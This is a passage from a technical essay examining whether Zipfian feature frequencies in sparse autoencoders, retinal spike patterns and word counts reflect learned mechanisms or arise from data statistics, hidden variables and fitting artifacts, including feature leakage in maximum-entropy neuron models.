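They take the persistence of these patterns across SAE sizes as strong evidence for a "Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis", in which a few features carry most of the important information. R² is high for almost any sorted data, so departures from a straight line are more informative. Squared activations, like frequencies, drop sharply among the least-used features.

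At the other end of the plot, the frequencies cannot follow 1/rank. The smallest SAE has 16,384 features, and 64 of them are active on each token. If frequencies were exactly proportional to 1/rank, the top feature would have to fire 6.2 times per token, but a feature can fire at most once. The closest possible curve has about seven features that fire on every token, followed by a 1/rank decline.

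On that curve, the rarest feature would fire about 45 times in the 100,000 test tokens, or about 20 times with a rank exponent of 1.2. Chance typically shifts counts of this size by only 4 to 7, so sampling noise does not explain the sharp drop among rare features. The drop could come from the SAE, because training may have left some of its features unused. Some SAEs are trained with an extra loss to reduce the number of features that never fire, which would also change this part of the curve.

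Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found a similar pattern in text-retrieval models, which turn documents and queries into vectors for search. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 16 active per token, on the token activations of three such models. They treated the features as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. BM25 suits words partly because word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law.

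Clavié and colleagues plotted the feature frequencies of one of the three models over MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. They call the features Zipfian in nature but "not a perfect fit". A few features at the top are saturated, and the rest of the curve falls less steeply than the curve for words. Counting passages instead of tokens would produce some of this saturation, because a feature that fires independently on 5% of tokens appears in about 95% of 60-token passages.

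They also used a language model to sort the features by what they respond to. About a third are lexical, meaning they respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", in any context. Another 10% respond to a narrow concept and the rest to a broad topic. A lexical feature fires about as often as its word occurs, so the frequencies of a large share of the features come directly from the text.

Broader features can have the same exponent too. If a feature fires on any of m unrelated words, its frequency is the sum of theirs. When that sum is large, most of it usually comes from the most common word, so the chance of a very high frequency is about m times the chance for one word, and the exponent stays the same. If a feature fires on an independent random share of a word's occurrences, its frequency is a product like XY above, which also has the same exponent. Neither case requires the network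 to organise its features by importance.

But the text does not completely determine the frequencies. Clavié and colleagues plotted the same curve for SPLADE, a retrieval model that learns a sparse set of word weights for each text. On the same passages, SPLADE lacks the few dominant features that occur in natural language. Its training objective includes an explicit penalty that encourages sparsity, which may suppress features that fire almost everywhere and so remove part of the power law that the text supplies.

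A near-Zipfian curve is also weak evidence that features are useful. When Clavié and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a language model without retrieval training, BERT's average search score was 0.245, compared with 0.474 to 0.526 for the retrieval models. Retrieval training clearly mattered for search, but its effect may not be visible in the frequency curve alone.

### Benchmarks that assume the answer

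Synthetic benchmarks are not evidence that network features follow Zipf's law, because their designers choose the frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* gives its 16,384 features base firing probabilities between 0.4 and 0.0005 from a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 0.5. If this is a rank exponent, it corresponds to α = 3, a much lighter tail than Peter and Søgaard measured.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different distribution of firing probabilities for their synthetic data. They drew the logarithm of each probability uniformly, with probabilities from about 0.000003 to 0.06, to imitate the long tails found in practice. The density of the probabilities is therefore proportional to 1/p between those limits. This is the maximum-entropy distribution when equal intervals of ln p have equal prior weight and the limits are the only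 constraint.

Such data can still show how an SAE distorts known feature frequencies. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on 3,200 synthetic features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In a real network, the rare end of an SAE's frequency plot may therefore reflect the SAE more than the network's features.

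### Networks with random weights

The random-weights baseline tests inheritance more directly, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation;
- the model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
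- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector instead of its embedding.

Each SAE had 64 features per activation dimension and 32 active features per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. To score interpretability, a language model described each of 100 sampled features and then tried to identify the tokens on which that feature was active.

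Trained and random networks got similar scores in many settings, though the gap between them was larger for small models than for large ones. The control, which has trained weights but no stable link between a word and its vector, scored near chance. The scores therefore seem to depend more on that link than on what the other weights have learned.

A linear layer shows how a random network could preserve the features of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists how strongly each feature is active, with most entries zero. A layer with weights W turns this into

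Wx = (WD)z.

W changes the directions but not z, so an SAE that recovered z from the output would give the same firing frequencies as in the input, whatever W is.

Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed synthetic data through small random networks with a nonlinearity. The outputs kept the sparse structure of the inputs. Even Gaussian inputs, which have no sparse features, gave outputs that an SAE could represent relatively sparsely. Random networks may therefore both preserve sparse structure and create it, but Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect dominates in transformers.

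The entropy of each feature's activity over distinct tokens was one measurement by Heap and colleagues that did separate trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It rises with depth in trained models, but in random models it is usually lower and does not rise in the same way, so most of their features respond to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

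This suggests that SAEs on random transformers should have roughly Zipfian firing frequencies, because a feature that responds to one token can inherit that token's frequency. Heap and colleagues do not report the distribution of firing frequencies, so their results do not test this prediction. If it is right, a near-Zipfian plot for a trained model is not evidence of learning, and only a difference between the trained and random plots would need a learned mechanism to explain it.

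### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on activations from two trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder's directions. A second let each direction move as long as its cosine with its starting value stayed at least 0.8. A third fixed the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each feature.

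The table gives results for one type of SAE, with 160 active features per token, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
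| Decoder almost fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the SAE with the almost fixed decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses one baseline for probing and another for editing. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and SAE types, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time, and it was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Training the SAE helps, but much less than its high scores alone would suggest.

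They report that dead features, which fire less than once per million tokens, made up 0.1% of features in the fully trained SAE, 0.5% with a fixed decoder and 1% with a fixed encoder. They do not report the full distribution of firing frequencies.

The fixed decoder does provide a useful null for Peter and Søgaard's third power law, the one in the decoder's covariance. If 16,384 independent directions were spread evenly over Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, the eigenvalues would lie between about 0.39 and 1.89 times their mean. A power law would be easy to distinguish from that null. But for the fixed decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations and scaled them to unit length. Apart from the effect of that scaling, such a decoder has the same spectrum as the activations, even though none of its directions are learned.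 The measured power law could therefore be another case in which a power law in the data produces one in the result.

### What each comparison holds fixed

A random-weights baseline keeps the architecture and the data, so it tests whether they can produce the observed firing frequencies without training. A maximum-entropy null instead tests whether a stated list of averages, which is all it preserves, is enough to predict those frequencies.

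| Comparison | What stays the same | What becomes random | What the same frequency plot would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Architecture, text, SAE training | Weights of the network | The network did not need to learn |
| SAE with random parts | Trained network, text | Part of the SAE | The SAE did not need to learn that part |
| Gaussian activations with matched covariance | Mean and covariance of the activations, SAE training | Everything else about the activations | The mean and covariance are enough |

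Heap and colleagues draw the weights of their Gaussian networks from the maximum-entropy distribution with the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The architecture and the text then determine the activations. The covariance of these activations can be very different from that of the trained network's, but they keep structure that a Gaussian null for activations would remove, such as token identity. A trained network could therefore differ from one of these nulls and match the other.

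The scale of the random weights also matters. The networks with matched means and variances resembled the trained models more closely than the networks at initialisation did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, comparing trained models only with networks at initialisation would lead us to attribute some effects of scale to learned features.

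A random-weights baseline also has no formula for the probability of a given set of feature frequencies. To compare the baseline with another model by likelihood, an analyst would have to train SAEs on many random networks and estimate the frequency distribution from them.

A baseline that keeps both the architecture and the data also cannot separate their contributions. An analyst could separate them by running the same random networks on artificial text in which every token is equally common. If the SAE feature frequencies then became nearly equal, the original power law came from the token frequencies. If a power law remained, the random network or the SAE must have produced it.

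### Power laws without power-law data

A transformer can also show a power law in its behaviour when its training data has none. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of random walks on a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges. Every pair of nodes was equally likely to be connected, so the walks visit most nodes about equally often. Neither the visit frequencies nor the spectrum of the graph follows a power law.

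The test loss, minus the part that no model can remove, still fell as a power of model size (mean exponent 1.03) and of the amount of data (mean exponent 0.75). Power-law fits had a mean squared error about 7 times smaller than exponential fits for model size, and 24 times smaller for data. As with heavy-tailed spectra, a better fit than an exponential is weak evidence for an exact power law.

Simple counting produces a power law in this task, even when the data contain none. A model that estimates the transition probabilities from D observed steps has an excess loss of about B/D, where B is a constant, because averaging D observations reduces the variance in proportion to 1/D. The transformers improved more slowly than this, so counting does not explain their exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with a graph in which the number of edges per node follows a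 power law.

For natural language, there is good evidence that the data sets the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls as n^(−β). With P training tokens, the sampling noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance

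n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The gap between the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles. On TinyStories, GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers gave consistent values of γ. The predicted exponents agreed well with the measured loss curves on both datasets. Test loss on language data therefore seems to meet the criterion that different architectures give the same exponent. This evidence is not fully independent of the networks, because γ was estimated from the losses of trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues also assume that a model learns to use nearby context quickly, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

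The two results are compatible, because the statistics of language can determine the exponent for language models even though other tasks produce power laws without such statistics. However, both results concern test loss, and a power law in the loss does not imply one in the activations or features.

The random-graph transformers would still be a good place to look for the origin of internal power laws, by measuring their activation spectra and training SAEs on their activations. Since the walks contain no power law, if the SAE features had Zipfian frequencies, the pattern would have to come from the architecture, the training or the SAE. If the frequencies were nearly equal, word counts would become the leading explanation for the Zipfian features of language models.

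## Zipf's law in recorded neurons and in words

Researchers recording from living neurons met the same problem earlier. Patterns of active and silent cells in the retina follow Zipf's law, and maximum-entropy models fitted to the recordings resemble physical systems at a critical point. Some physicists concluded that the retina tunes itself to such a point. Others replied that any shared influence on the cells, or the fitting itself, would give the same result.

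### The retina at an apparent critical point

Ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain as brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the main experiments, researchers laid a piece of salamander retina on an array of electrodes, showed it a film, and recorded which cells spiked in each 20-millisecond bin. Each bin gives a pattern of ones and zeros, like one row in a table of SAE firings.

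*Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (Mora and Bialek, 2010) reviews models that fix every cell's firing rate and every pair's correlation, which gives the Ising model described earlier. The correlations are weak, about 0.1 or less, yet a model with independent cells misjudged the frequencies of ten-cell patterns by many orders of magnitude. Adding the pairwise correlations corrected most of these errors. In groups of up to ten cells, they accounted for about 90% of the entropy difference between independent cells and the data. A model of all 40 recorded cells also predicted the correlations among triples and the distribution of the number of cells active at once, neither of which was used in the fit.

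Zipf's law appears in the raw pattern counts, and the match improves as the group grows. Mora and Bialek explain why a physicist would see this as a sign of criticality. Define the energy of a pattern as E = −ln P, where P is its probability, and let S(E) be the logarithm of the number of patterns with energy close to E. Physicists call S(E) the entropy at that energy. The rank r of a pattern is the number of patterns with the same energy or less. In a large system most of these have energies close to E, so ln r ≈ S(E). Under Zipf's law P ∝ 1/r, so

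S(E) = E + constant.

In most large systems S(E) is a curve. Each higher-energy pattern is less probable, but there are more of them, and the two effects balance at a single energy, where the slope of S is 1. Nearly all observed patterns have about that energy. If S(E) is a straight line with slope 1, the effects balance at every energy, and the specific heat, which is the variance of the energy divided by the number of cells, grows without limit as the system grows. This divergence is a standard sign of a critical point.

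Researchers also test for criticality with an artificial temperature T. They raise every pattern's probability to the power 1/T and rescale, so T = 1 is the real network. In the models of up to 40 cells, the peak in specific heat sharpened and moved towards T = 1 as researchers added cells. The most pronounced peak that Mora and Bialek show comes from a synthetic network of 120 cells, with correlations drawn at random from the measured values.

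In *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2012) recorded 160 of the roughly 200 ganglion cells in a small patch of retina. Their model fixed only P(K), the probability that exactly K of N cells are active. When they extrapolated to very large N, the plot of entropy against energy was a straight line with slope 0.999 ± 0.004.

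This result is less surprising than it looks. The model gives equal probability to all patterns with K active cells. If C(N, K) is the number of such patterns, each has probability P(K)/C(N, K), so

E(K) = ln C(N, K) − ln P(K) = S(K) − ln P(K).

Energy and entropy per cell therefore agree whenever −ln P(K) is small compared with N. Independent cells fail this condition because P(K) falls exponentially with N except near the mean. Real cells meet it because the number active at once varies widely. The slope of 1 is another way of describing this wide variation, which the model is constrained to match in the data.

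In *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014) relied less on a model by counting patterns directly. Only about a thousand patterns of the 160 cells occurred often enough for a good estimate, but extrapolating counts from groups of different sizes to large N gave a slope of 0.974 ± 0.021. A model of 120 cells that fixed the firing rates, the pair correlations and P(K) extended the line over a factor of about 10¹⁰ in probability. The near-equality of energy and entropy is therefore a real property of the recordings, whatever its cause.

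### A hidden variable that affects every cell

A simple example produces the same line without any interactions or tuning. Suppose 100 cells fire independently, but all with the same probability z, and z changes from bin to bin, taking every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Someone who sees only the patterns must average over z. A pattern with K active cells then has probability

∫ z^K (1 − z)^(100−K) dz = 1 / [101 · C(100, K)],

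where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Its energy is ln C(100, K) + ln 101, so E = S + 4.6 exactly. The entropy ranges from 0 to 66.8 nats, so the constant is small by comparison. If z were always 0.5, every pattern would have the same probability and there would be no Zipf's law.

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, proved a much more general version. For a given pattern in a large network, one value of the hidden variable dominates the average, and the energy at that value equals the entropy to leading order in N. The shape of the hidden variable's distribution hardly matters if it is broad and does not narrow as N grows. In a calculation for 100 cells, energy and entropy were nearly equal for standard deviations of the hidden variable from 1 to 100, but not for 0.1. In simulations of 200 cells with unequal sensitivities,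 the rank plot had a slope of −1.012, or −1.011 when random interactions between the cells were added.

They also examined a single motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly, treating 40 successive one-millisecond bins as a pattern. The patterns came close to Zipf's law. Patterns from a simulated neuron, whose firing depended only on the moving image and a short recovery time after each spike, also came close.

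Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, give a shorter argument that needs no large-N limit. Let p(E) be the probability density of the energy of an observed pattern. A small energy interval contains dr patterns, each with probability e^(−E), so p(E) dE = e^(−E) dr. Integrating gives

ln r(E) = E + ln p̃(E),

where p̃(E) is a smoothed version of p that averages over energies just below E. Any departure from Zipf's law comes from the last term. If the energies span 40 nats and p̃ varies tenfold over that range, the last term changes by only 2.3. The distribution of energies must therefore be broad, but it need not be flat. A wide gap in it would break the law.

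The energies of N independent cells span too narrow a range to produce Zipf's law, because the width of that range grows only as √N while the range of ln r grows as N. A hidden variable that raises or lowers the activity of most cells together widens the range enough, because it shifts the energy by an amount proportional to N.

If this explanation is right, Zipf's law should disappear when the hidden variable is held fixed. Aitchison and colleagues recorded 30 ganglion cells from a mouse retina under flashes of uniform light. Nearly all the cells fired strongly just after a flash began and then less and less. Firing patterns from all times together followed Zipf's law, but patterns from any one moment after the start of the flash followed it much less closely or not at all.

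### Criticality from the analysis itself

How cells are grouped can also make the specific heat grow. Researchers usually draw small groups at random from one recording, so the average correlation between pairs is about the same at every group size. For n similar cells with an average correlation of 0.03, the variance of the number active is 1 + 0.03(n − 1) times its value for independent cells. That factor is 1.6 for 20 cells and 4.6 for 120. The energy of a pattern tends to rise with the number of active cells, so the variance of the energy, divided by n, grows too. *Signatures of criticality arise from random subsampling in simple population models* makes this objection with a simple model of retinal activity.

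Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011), in *On the criticality of inferred models*, argue that fitting favours models near critical points. Two parameter settings can be told apart only if the KL divergence between them is large enough for the amount of data. Near a critical point, a tiny change in the parameters greatly changes the model's averages, so a small region of parameter space contains many distinguishable models. If a well-designed experiment is about equally likely to produce data from any distinguishable model, most fits will land in that region. They present this last step as speculation, and real experiments may not sample models so evenly.

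Their simulation is stronger evidence. They generated events in 100 channels, where each event briefly raised the event rate in every channel. This process has no phase transition. They divided time into bins, as in the retinal work, and fitted a pairwise model. The fitted parameters came closest to a critical point when the bins were long enough to reveal correlations but short enough to separate most events. A sensible analyst would choose bins of that width. Trading records for 100 New York stocks gave similar parameters, with a peak in specific heat near T = 1. A pairwise model can therefore look critical even when the process that produced the data is not.

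### The defenders' reply

William Bialek and Leenoy Meshulam answer the critics in their review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*. They call the hidden-variable argument "simple but compelling" and accept the mathematics. They point out that every pairwise model can be rewritten as cells that respond independently to fluctuating hidden fields, so the two descriptions are compatible. But they object that no one has found a hidden variable that explains these recordings.

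In the retina, the obvious candidate for the source of correlation is the film. If it were the only source, cells would be uncorrelated at any fixed moment of a repeated film. Some pairs are, but many others are more strongly correlated at particular moments than overall. Tkačik and colleagues tested the same idea in 2014 by shuffling the repeats separately for each cell, which changed the probability that all the cells were silent by ten times the measurement error. In the hippocampus, a brain area that represents location, the natural candidate is the animal's position. A model in which the activity of about 100 mouse cells depends only on position underestimates the correlations among triples of cells and does not make energy equal to entropy.

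Meshulam and Bialek also check whether a single common field could explain recordings of about 1,500 hippocampal cells. The general argument applies only if the range of field values consistent with each pattern is much narrower than the field's total range. In these data the two ranges are within a factor of two of each other, so the argument may not apply.

The position model does not produce Zipf's law, which counts directly against that explanation. The retinal evidence is less decisive. It shows that the film does not cause all the correlations, but a hidden variable can spread the energies widely enough for Zipf's law while other causes add correlations. The hidden variable could also arise inside the network. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that the total activity of the cells might serve as one, but Meshulam and Bialek reply that this resembles calling a magnet's own magnetisation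 a hidden cause.

Tkačik and colleagues' other main argument is that real networks occupy a special position among similar ones. When they make the interactions in the fitted model weaker or stronger but keep the firing rates the same, the straight line relating entropy to energy bends and the specific heat falls. They doubt that fluctuating inputs could explain this.

However, the example with 100 cells and a shared firing probability behaves the same way. At temperature T, the probability that K cells are active is proportional to C(100, K) raised to the power 1 − 1/T. At T = 1, every K is equally likely. At T = 1.1, 50 active cells are about 430 times as likely as none, and at T = 0.9, none is about 1,700 times as likely as 50. Active and silent cells are interchangeable in this example, so every cell fires half the time at every temperature, and changing the temperature is the same as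 changing the interactions at fixed firing rates. A model of cells that don't interact therefore also appears to sit at a special point, because any distribution with E ≈ S does.

Experiments that change the input could help distinguish the two explanations, but the proposed ones don't do so cleanly. Tkačik and colleagues predict that a sudden change in the retina's input should push it away from criticality until it adapts. Schwab and colleagues would expect something similar, because their mechanism needs cells that respond over the whole range of the hidden variable, and adaptation helps cells do this. Signs of criticality under very different films don't distinguish the explanations either, because in one of those films the whole screen flickered, which gave every cell a shared, widely varying input.

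The dispute is still open. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, describes it neutrally, and *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, published in November 2025, lists the divergence of the specific heat among the evidence for tuning. The linear relation between entropy and energy shows that pattern probabilities vary over an enormous range, but not that the network is tuned.

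### Letter pairs and the frequencies of words

Word frequencies allow a cleaner test of a maximum-entropy model, because a large collection of books gives the probability of almost every common word. In *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes*, Corral and García del Muro (2019) used more than 40,000 English books from Project Gutenberg. They kept words of up to six letters that occurred at least 10,000 times, which left 5,081 distinct words and 1.6 billion occurrences.

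They treated each word as six positions, with blanks after shorter words. For each of the 15 pairs of positions, they fixed how often each two-letter combination occurs, such as c in the first position and a in the second. The maximum-entropy probability of a word is then the exponential of a sum of 15 terms, one for each pair of positions.

The rank plot from this model has a power-law range like that of the real words, with tail exponents α of 1.89 for the model and 1.81 for the real words. The model's six most common words are also correct and in the right order: "the", "of", "and", "to", "a" and "in". For less common words, the predicted probabilities scatter widely around the observed ones. The model spreads probability over more than two million strings of letters, most of them extremely rare. It ranks "whe", which is not among the 5,081 words, as the 40th most common word in English.

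The model's entropy is 9.90 bits, and the real words' entropy is 8.35 bits. Because the model closely reproduces the letter-pair frequencies, the difference of 1.55 bits (1.07 nats) is the KL divergence per word. The model therefore gives each word about a third of its true probability, on a geometric average over running text.

Even the success with common words comes partly from the constraints themselves. The letter-pair frequencies count every occurrence of a word, so "th" is common at the start largely because "the" is common. An "a" followed by a blank can only be the word "a", so the constraints fix that word's probability. The letter-pair frequencies are also heavy-tailed, and Corral and García del Muro fit them with power laws over short ranges.

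The formula of Aitchison and colleagues suggests why the power-law range is easy to reproduce. Adding 15 varying terms gives words a very broad range of energies, and a broad range is usually enough to produce an approximate Zipf's law, whether or not each word has the correct energy.

A rank plot discards the identity of the items, so a model can match it perfectly and still be wrong about every item. In the imaginary SAE with four features, A, B, C and D fired 8, 4, 2 and 2 times. A model that swaps the probabilities of A and D has the same rank plot as the observed frequencies, but its log-likelihood is −27.73, worse than the uniform model's −22.18. Predicting the distribution of frequencies is therefore a weaker success than predicting the frequency of each item. The pairwise models of the retina achieved the stronger success by predicting the frequencies of individual ten-cell patterns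 well. This result does not depend on whether the retina is critical.

### What a hidden variable explains

A hidden variable may also explain Zipf's law in words. Aitchison and colleagues split words by part of speech and found that most classes, such as nouns, do not follow the law on their own, although verbs roughly do. Mixing the classes produces the broad range of word frequencies, because English has a few very common conjunctions and many rare nouns. Differences between the classes' average energies account for 58% of the variance in energy. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, simulated language and got a Zipfian distribution only by combining differences in the size of word classes with differences in how specific the words' meanings are.

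The same measure can show that a hidden variable is not the main cause of Zipf's law. Antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish follow the law, and sequence length, a plausible hidden variable, accounted for less than half of the variance in energy in 12 of the fish. Sequences of any single length also followed the law. A model of random growth and decay explains these data better.

Explaining Zipf's law by a hidden variable is more specific than imposing a constraint but less specific than proposing a mechanism. Fixing the average logarithm of the frequencies reproduces a power law but does not predict where it should fail. A hidden-variable explanation predicts that the law will weaken or vanish when the variable is held constant. It does not explain why the variable takes the values it does, so a theory of language still has to explain why a typical noun is rarer than a typical conjunction.

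Researchers could apply this test to artificial networks. Song and colleagues found a power law in the patterns of on-off units in a deep belief network, the same kind of data as the retinal recordings. If thicker handwriting switches on more units, stroke thickness could be the hidden variable, in which case the law should weaken among images with equally thick strokes. Researchers could also plot the firing frequencies of SAE features separately for features that respond to single words and those that respond to broad topics. If neither group followed Zipf's law on its own, the mixture of feature types would explain much of the overall pattern.

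## When a good maximum-entropy fit hides a mechanism

A hidden variable can produce signs of criticality in cells that do not interact. Conversely, a model without interactions can fit a recording so well that an analyst wrongly concludes that no interactions shaped the data. This happens when the missing interaction is correlated with quantities in the model, because the fitted parameters for those quantities then compensate for it. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, call this feature leakage and work out when it occurs.

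### The case for simple neurons

Safaai and Sabatini were responding to a maximum-entropy analysis of recordings from the mouse hippocampus, the mouse visual cortex and the worm *C. elegans*. The analysis uses a conditional model, which takes the recorded inputs x_1, …, x_n as given and describes only how an output neuron y responds to them. All the neurons are either on (1) or off (0) in each time bin. The constraints are how often the output fires and how often it fires together with each input. The maximum-entropy model is then

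P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ w_i x_i)).

The log-odds of firing, ln[P/(1 − P)], equal b + Σ w_i x_i. Each active input therefore adds a fixed amount to them, regardless of the other inputs.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) reports that dependencies on relatively few recorded neurons accounted for more than 90% of the output's entropy in the mouse recordings and 62% in *C. elegans*. In CA1, a region of the hippocampus, the model also predicted how often an output fires together with two or three inputs at once. It was not fitted to these frequencies, but more than 99.8% of its predictions were within experimental error. The fitted weights also recovered known features of the connections between neurons.

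These are strong predictive results. Dehghani, also a critic, says the study was careful about what it measured, since its weights describe statistical dependencies between recorded cells and not necessarily synapses. The dispute is over whether such a good fit also shows that neurons combine their inputs by simple addition.

### How a missing interaction changes the weights

Suppose the true log-odds contain an extra term λx_1x_2, so that two inputs have an additional effect when both are active. Leaving this term out of the fit slightly changes the estimates of b and the weights. For small λ, we can derive these changes, Δb and Δw_i, in three steps.

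First, a small change d in the log-odds changes the firing probability by v·d, where v = P(1 − P). The missing term therefore changes the probability by v(x)λx_1x_2, and the new parameters change it by v(x)(Δb + Σ Δw_i x_i).

Second, the fitted model has to match the observed firing rate and the rates of firing together with each input. The two changes must therefore agree on average:

⟨v(x) [λx_1x_2 − Δb − Σ Δw_i x_i] f(x)⟩ = 0 for f(x) = 1, x_1, …, x_n,

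where the average runs over the recorded inputs.

Third, these are the equations of a weighted least-squares regression of λx_1x_2 on the inputs. Each Δw_i is λ times the coefficient of x_i in the same regression of x_1x_2. The weights stay the same only if x_1x_2 has no linear relation to the inputs in the recorded data.

The same regression determines the misfit. Let r(x) be the part of x_1x_2 that the regression cannot reproduce. When two models of an on-off variable have log-odds that differ by a small d, the KL divergence between them is about ½vd², so the misfit that remains is

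D ≈ ½ λ² ⟨v(x) r(x)²⟩.

Only r(x) appears in this formula, because the changed weights already account for the rest of the interaction. A small D can mean that the interaction is weak, or that it is strong but easy to predict from the individual inputs. A mechanism's effect can therefore be in either part when we split the misfit of a simpler null into what the constraints explain and what is left over.

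### Two mechanisms with the same fit

In the extreme case, r(x) is zero and nothing is left over. Suppose a third recorded neuron fires exactly when the first two fire together, so x_3 = x_1x_2 in every time bin. Consider two rules for the output's log-odds:

−3 + 3x_1x_2 and −3 + 3x_3.

The simple model fits perfectly with a weight of 3 on x_3, even if the output neuron responds to the combination of x_1 and x_2 and has no connection to x_3. The simple model and a model of the real mechanism give the same probability for every recorded input, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish them.

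An experiment could distinguish the two rules by making the third neuron fire while the first is silent. The output would still fire with probability 0.05 under the first rule, but with probability 0.5 under the second.

### Why sparse inputs leak

Partial leakage is more common than this extreme case, and it is particularly strong when the inputs are rarely active. Let p_i be the firing rate of input i and δ_i = x_i − p_i its deviation from that rate. Then

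x_1x_2 = p_1p_2 + p_1δ_2 + p_2δ_1 + δ_1δ_2.

A model without interactions can reproduce the first three terms exactly, so the interaction proper is δ_1δ_2. It leaks into the weight of x_1 if the two are correlated. Their covariance is the average of δ_1²δ_2. Because x_1 is 0 or 1, its square equals itself, which gives

δ_1² = (1 − 2p_1)δ_1 + p_1(1 − p_1).

Multiplying by δ_2 and averaging removes the last term, and the covariance is

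(1 − 2p_1) · Cov(x_1, x_2).

An input that is active half the time has a factor of 0, so there is no leak. An input with p = 0.05 has a factor of 0.9, so nearly all of the ordinary covariance between the inputs becomes leakage.

For example, suppose two inputs each fire 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and v(x) is roughly constant. An omitted interaction λδ_1δ_2 raises each fitted weight by 0.30λ, and only 39% of the interaction's variance remains in the misfit. If the inputs were uncorrelated, all of it would remain.

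### A purely interactive rule that looks additive

Safaai and Sabatini tested the effect on simulated neurons whose response they knew. Each output had 32 inputs, and its log-odds depended only on centred products like δ_1δ_2, for 120 randomly chosen pairs, so no input had an effect of its own. They generated the inputs from correlated Gaussian variables, either unchanged or transformed, for example into on-off inputs active 20% of the time. They then measured how much of the inputs' information about the output a model without interactions could capture.

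| Correlation of the underlying Gaussian variables | On-off inputs | Exponential inputs | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 56% | 0% |

At the highest correlation, the simple model appears to explain 84% of a response that consists entirely of interactions. The on-off inputs are less correlated than the values in the table's first column, because turning a Gaussian variable into an on-off one weakens its correlations. Gaussian inputs show no leakage at any correlation, because the symmetry of their distribution makes the average of δ_1²δ_2 zero.

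A model that included the pairwise products predicted new data better in every case. A likelihood comparison can therefore still detect a partly absorbed interaction, but only if one of the models includes it. Held-out data alone do not protect against leakage, because they usually come from the same input distribution as the fitting data.

A model can also predict how often several neurons fire together and still miss the mechanism. In another simulation, the output's log-odds rose when exactly one input of a pair was active but not when both were. Both inputs of a pair were active in only 0.5% of cases, so the rule looked like simple addition on nearly all the data. The model without interactions captured 91% of the available information and almost perfectly predicted how often the output fired together with two, three or four inputs (R² of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96). It captured almost none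 of the information when all input combinations were equally common.

Leakage also occurs over time. Safaai and Sabatini simulated an output that responded only to its inputs in the previous time bin. When the inputs changed slowly, a model that used only the current inputs predicted the delayed relations with an R² of 0.996.

### Reweighting the inputs

If a good fit depends on which inputs are common, changing the input frequencies should reveal it. The analyst first estimates the output's firing probability for every combination of inputs, then keeps those probabilities fixed, changes how often each combination occurs, and refits the simple model. If the response is additive, the model will fit whatever the frequencies are.

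Safaai and Sabatini applied this test to the CA1 recording from the original study, which has 1,485 neurons and 70,338 time bins. The typical neuron is active in 1.3% of bins, so its leakage factor is 0.97. Most pairs of neurons are almost uncorrelated, though, and leakage requires correlation. The test also requires enough data for every combination of inputs, so they used only three inputs, or eight combinations, at a time.

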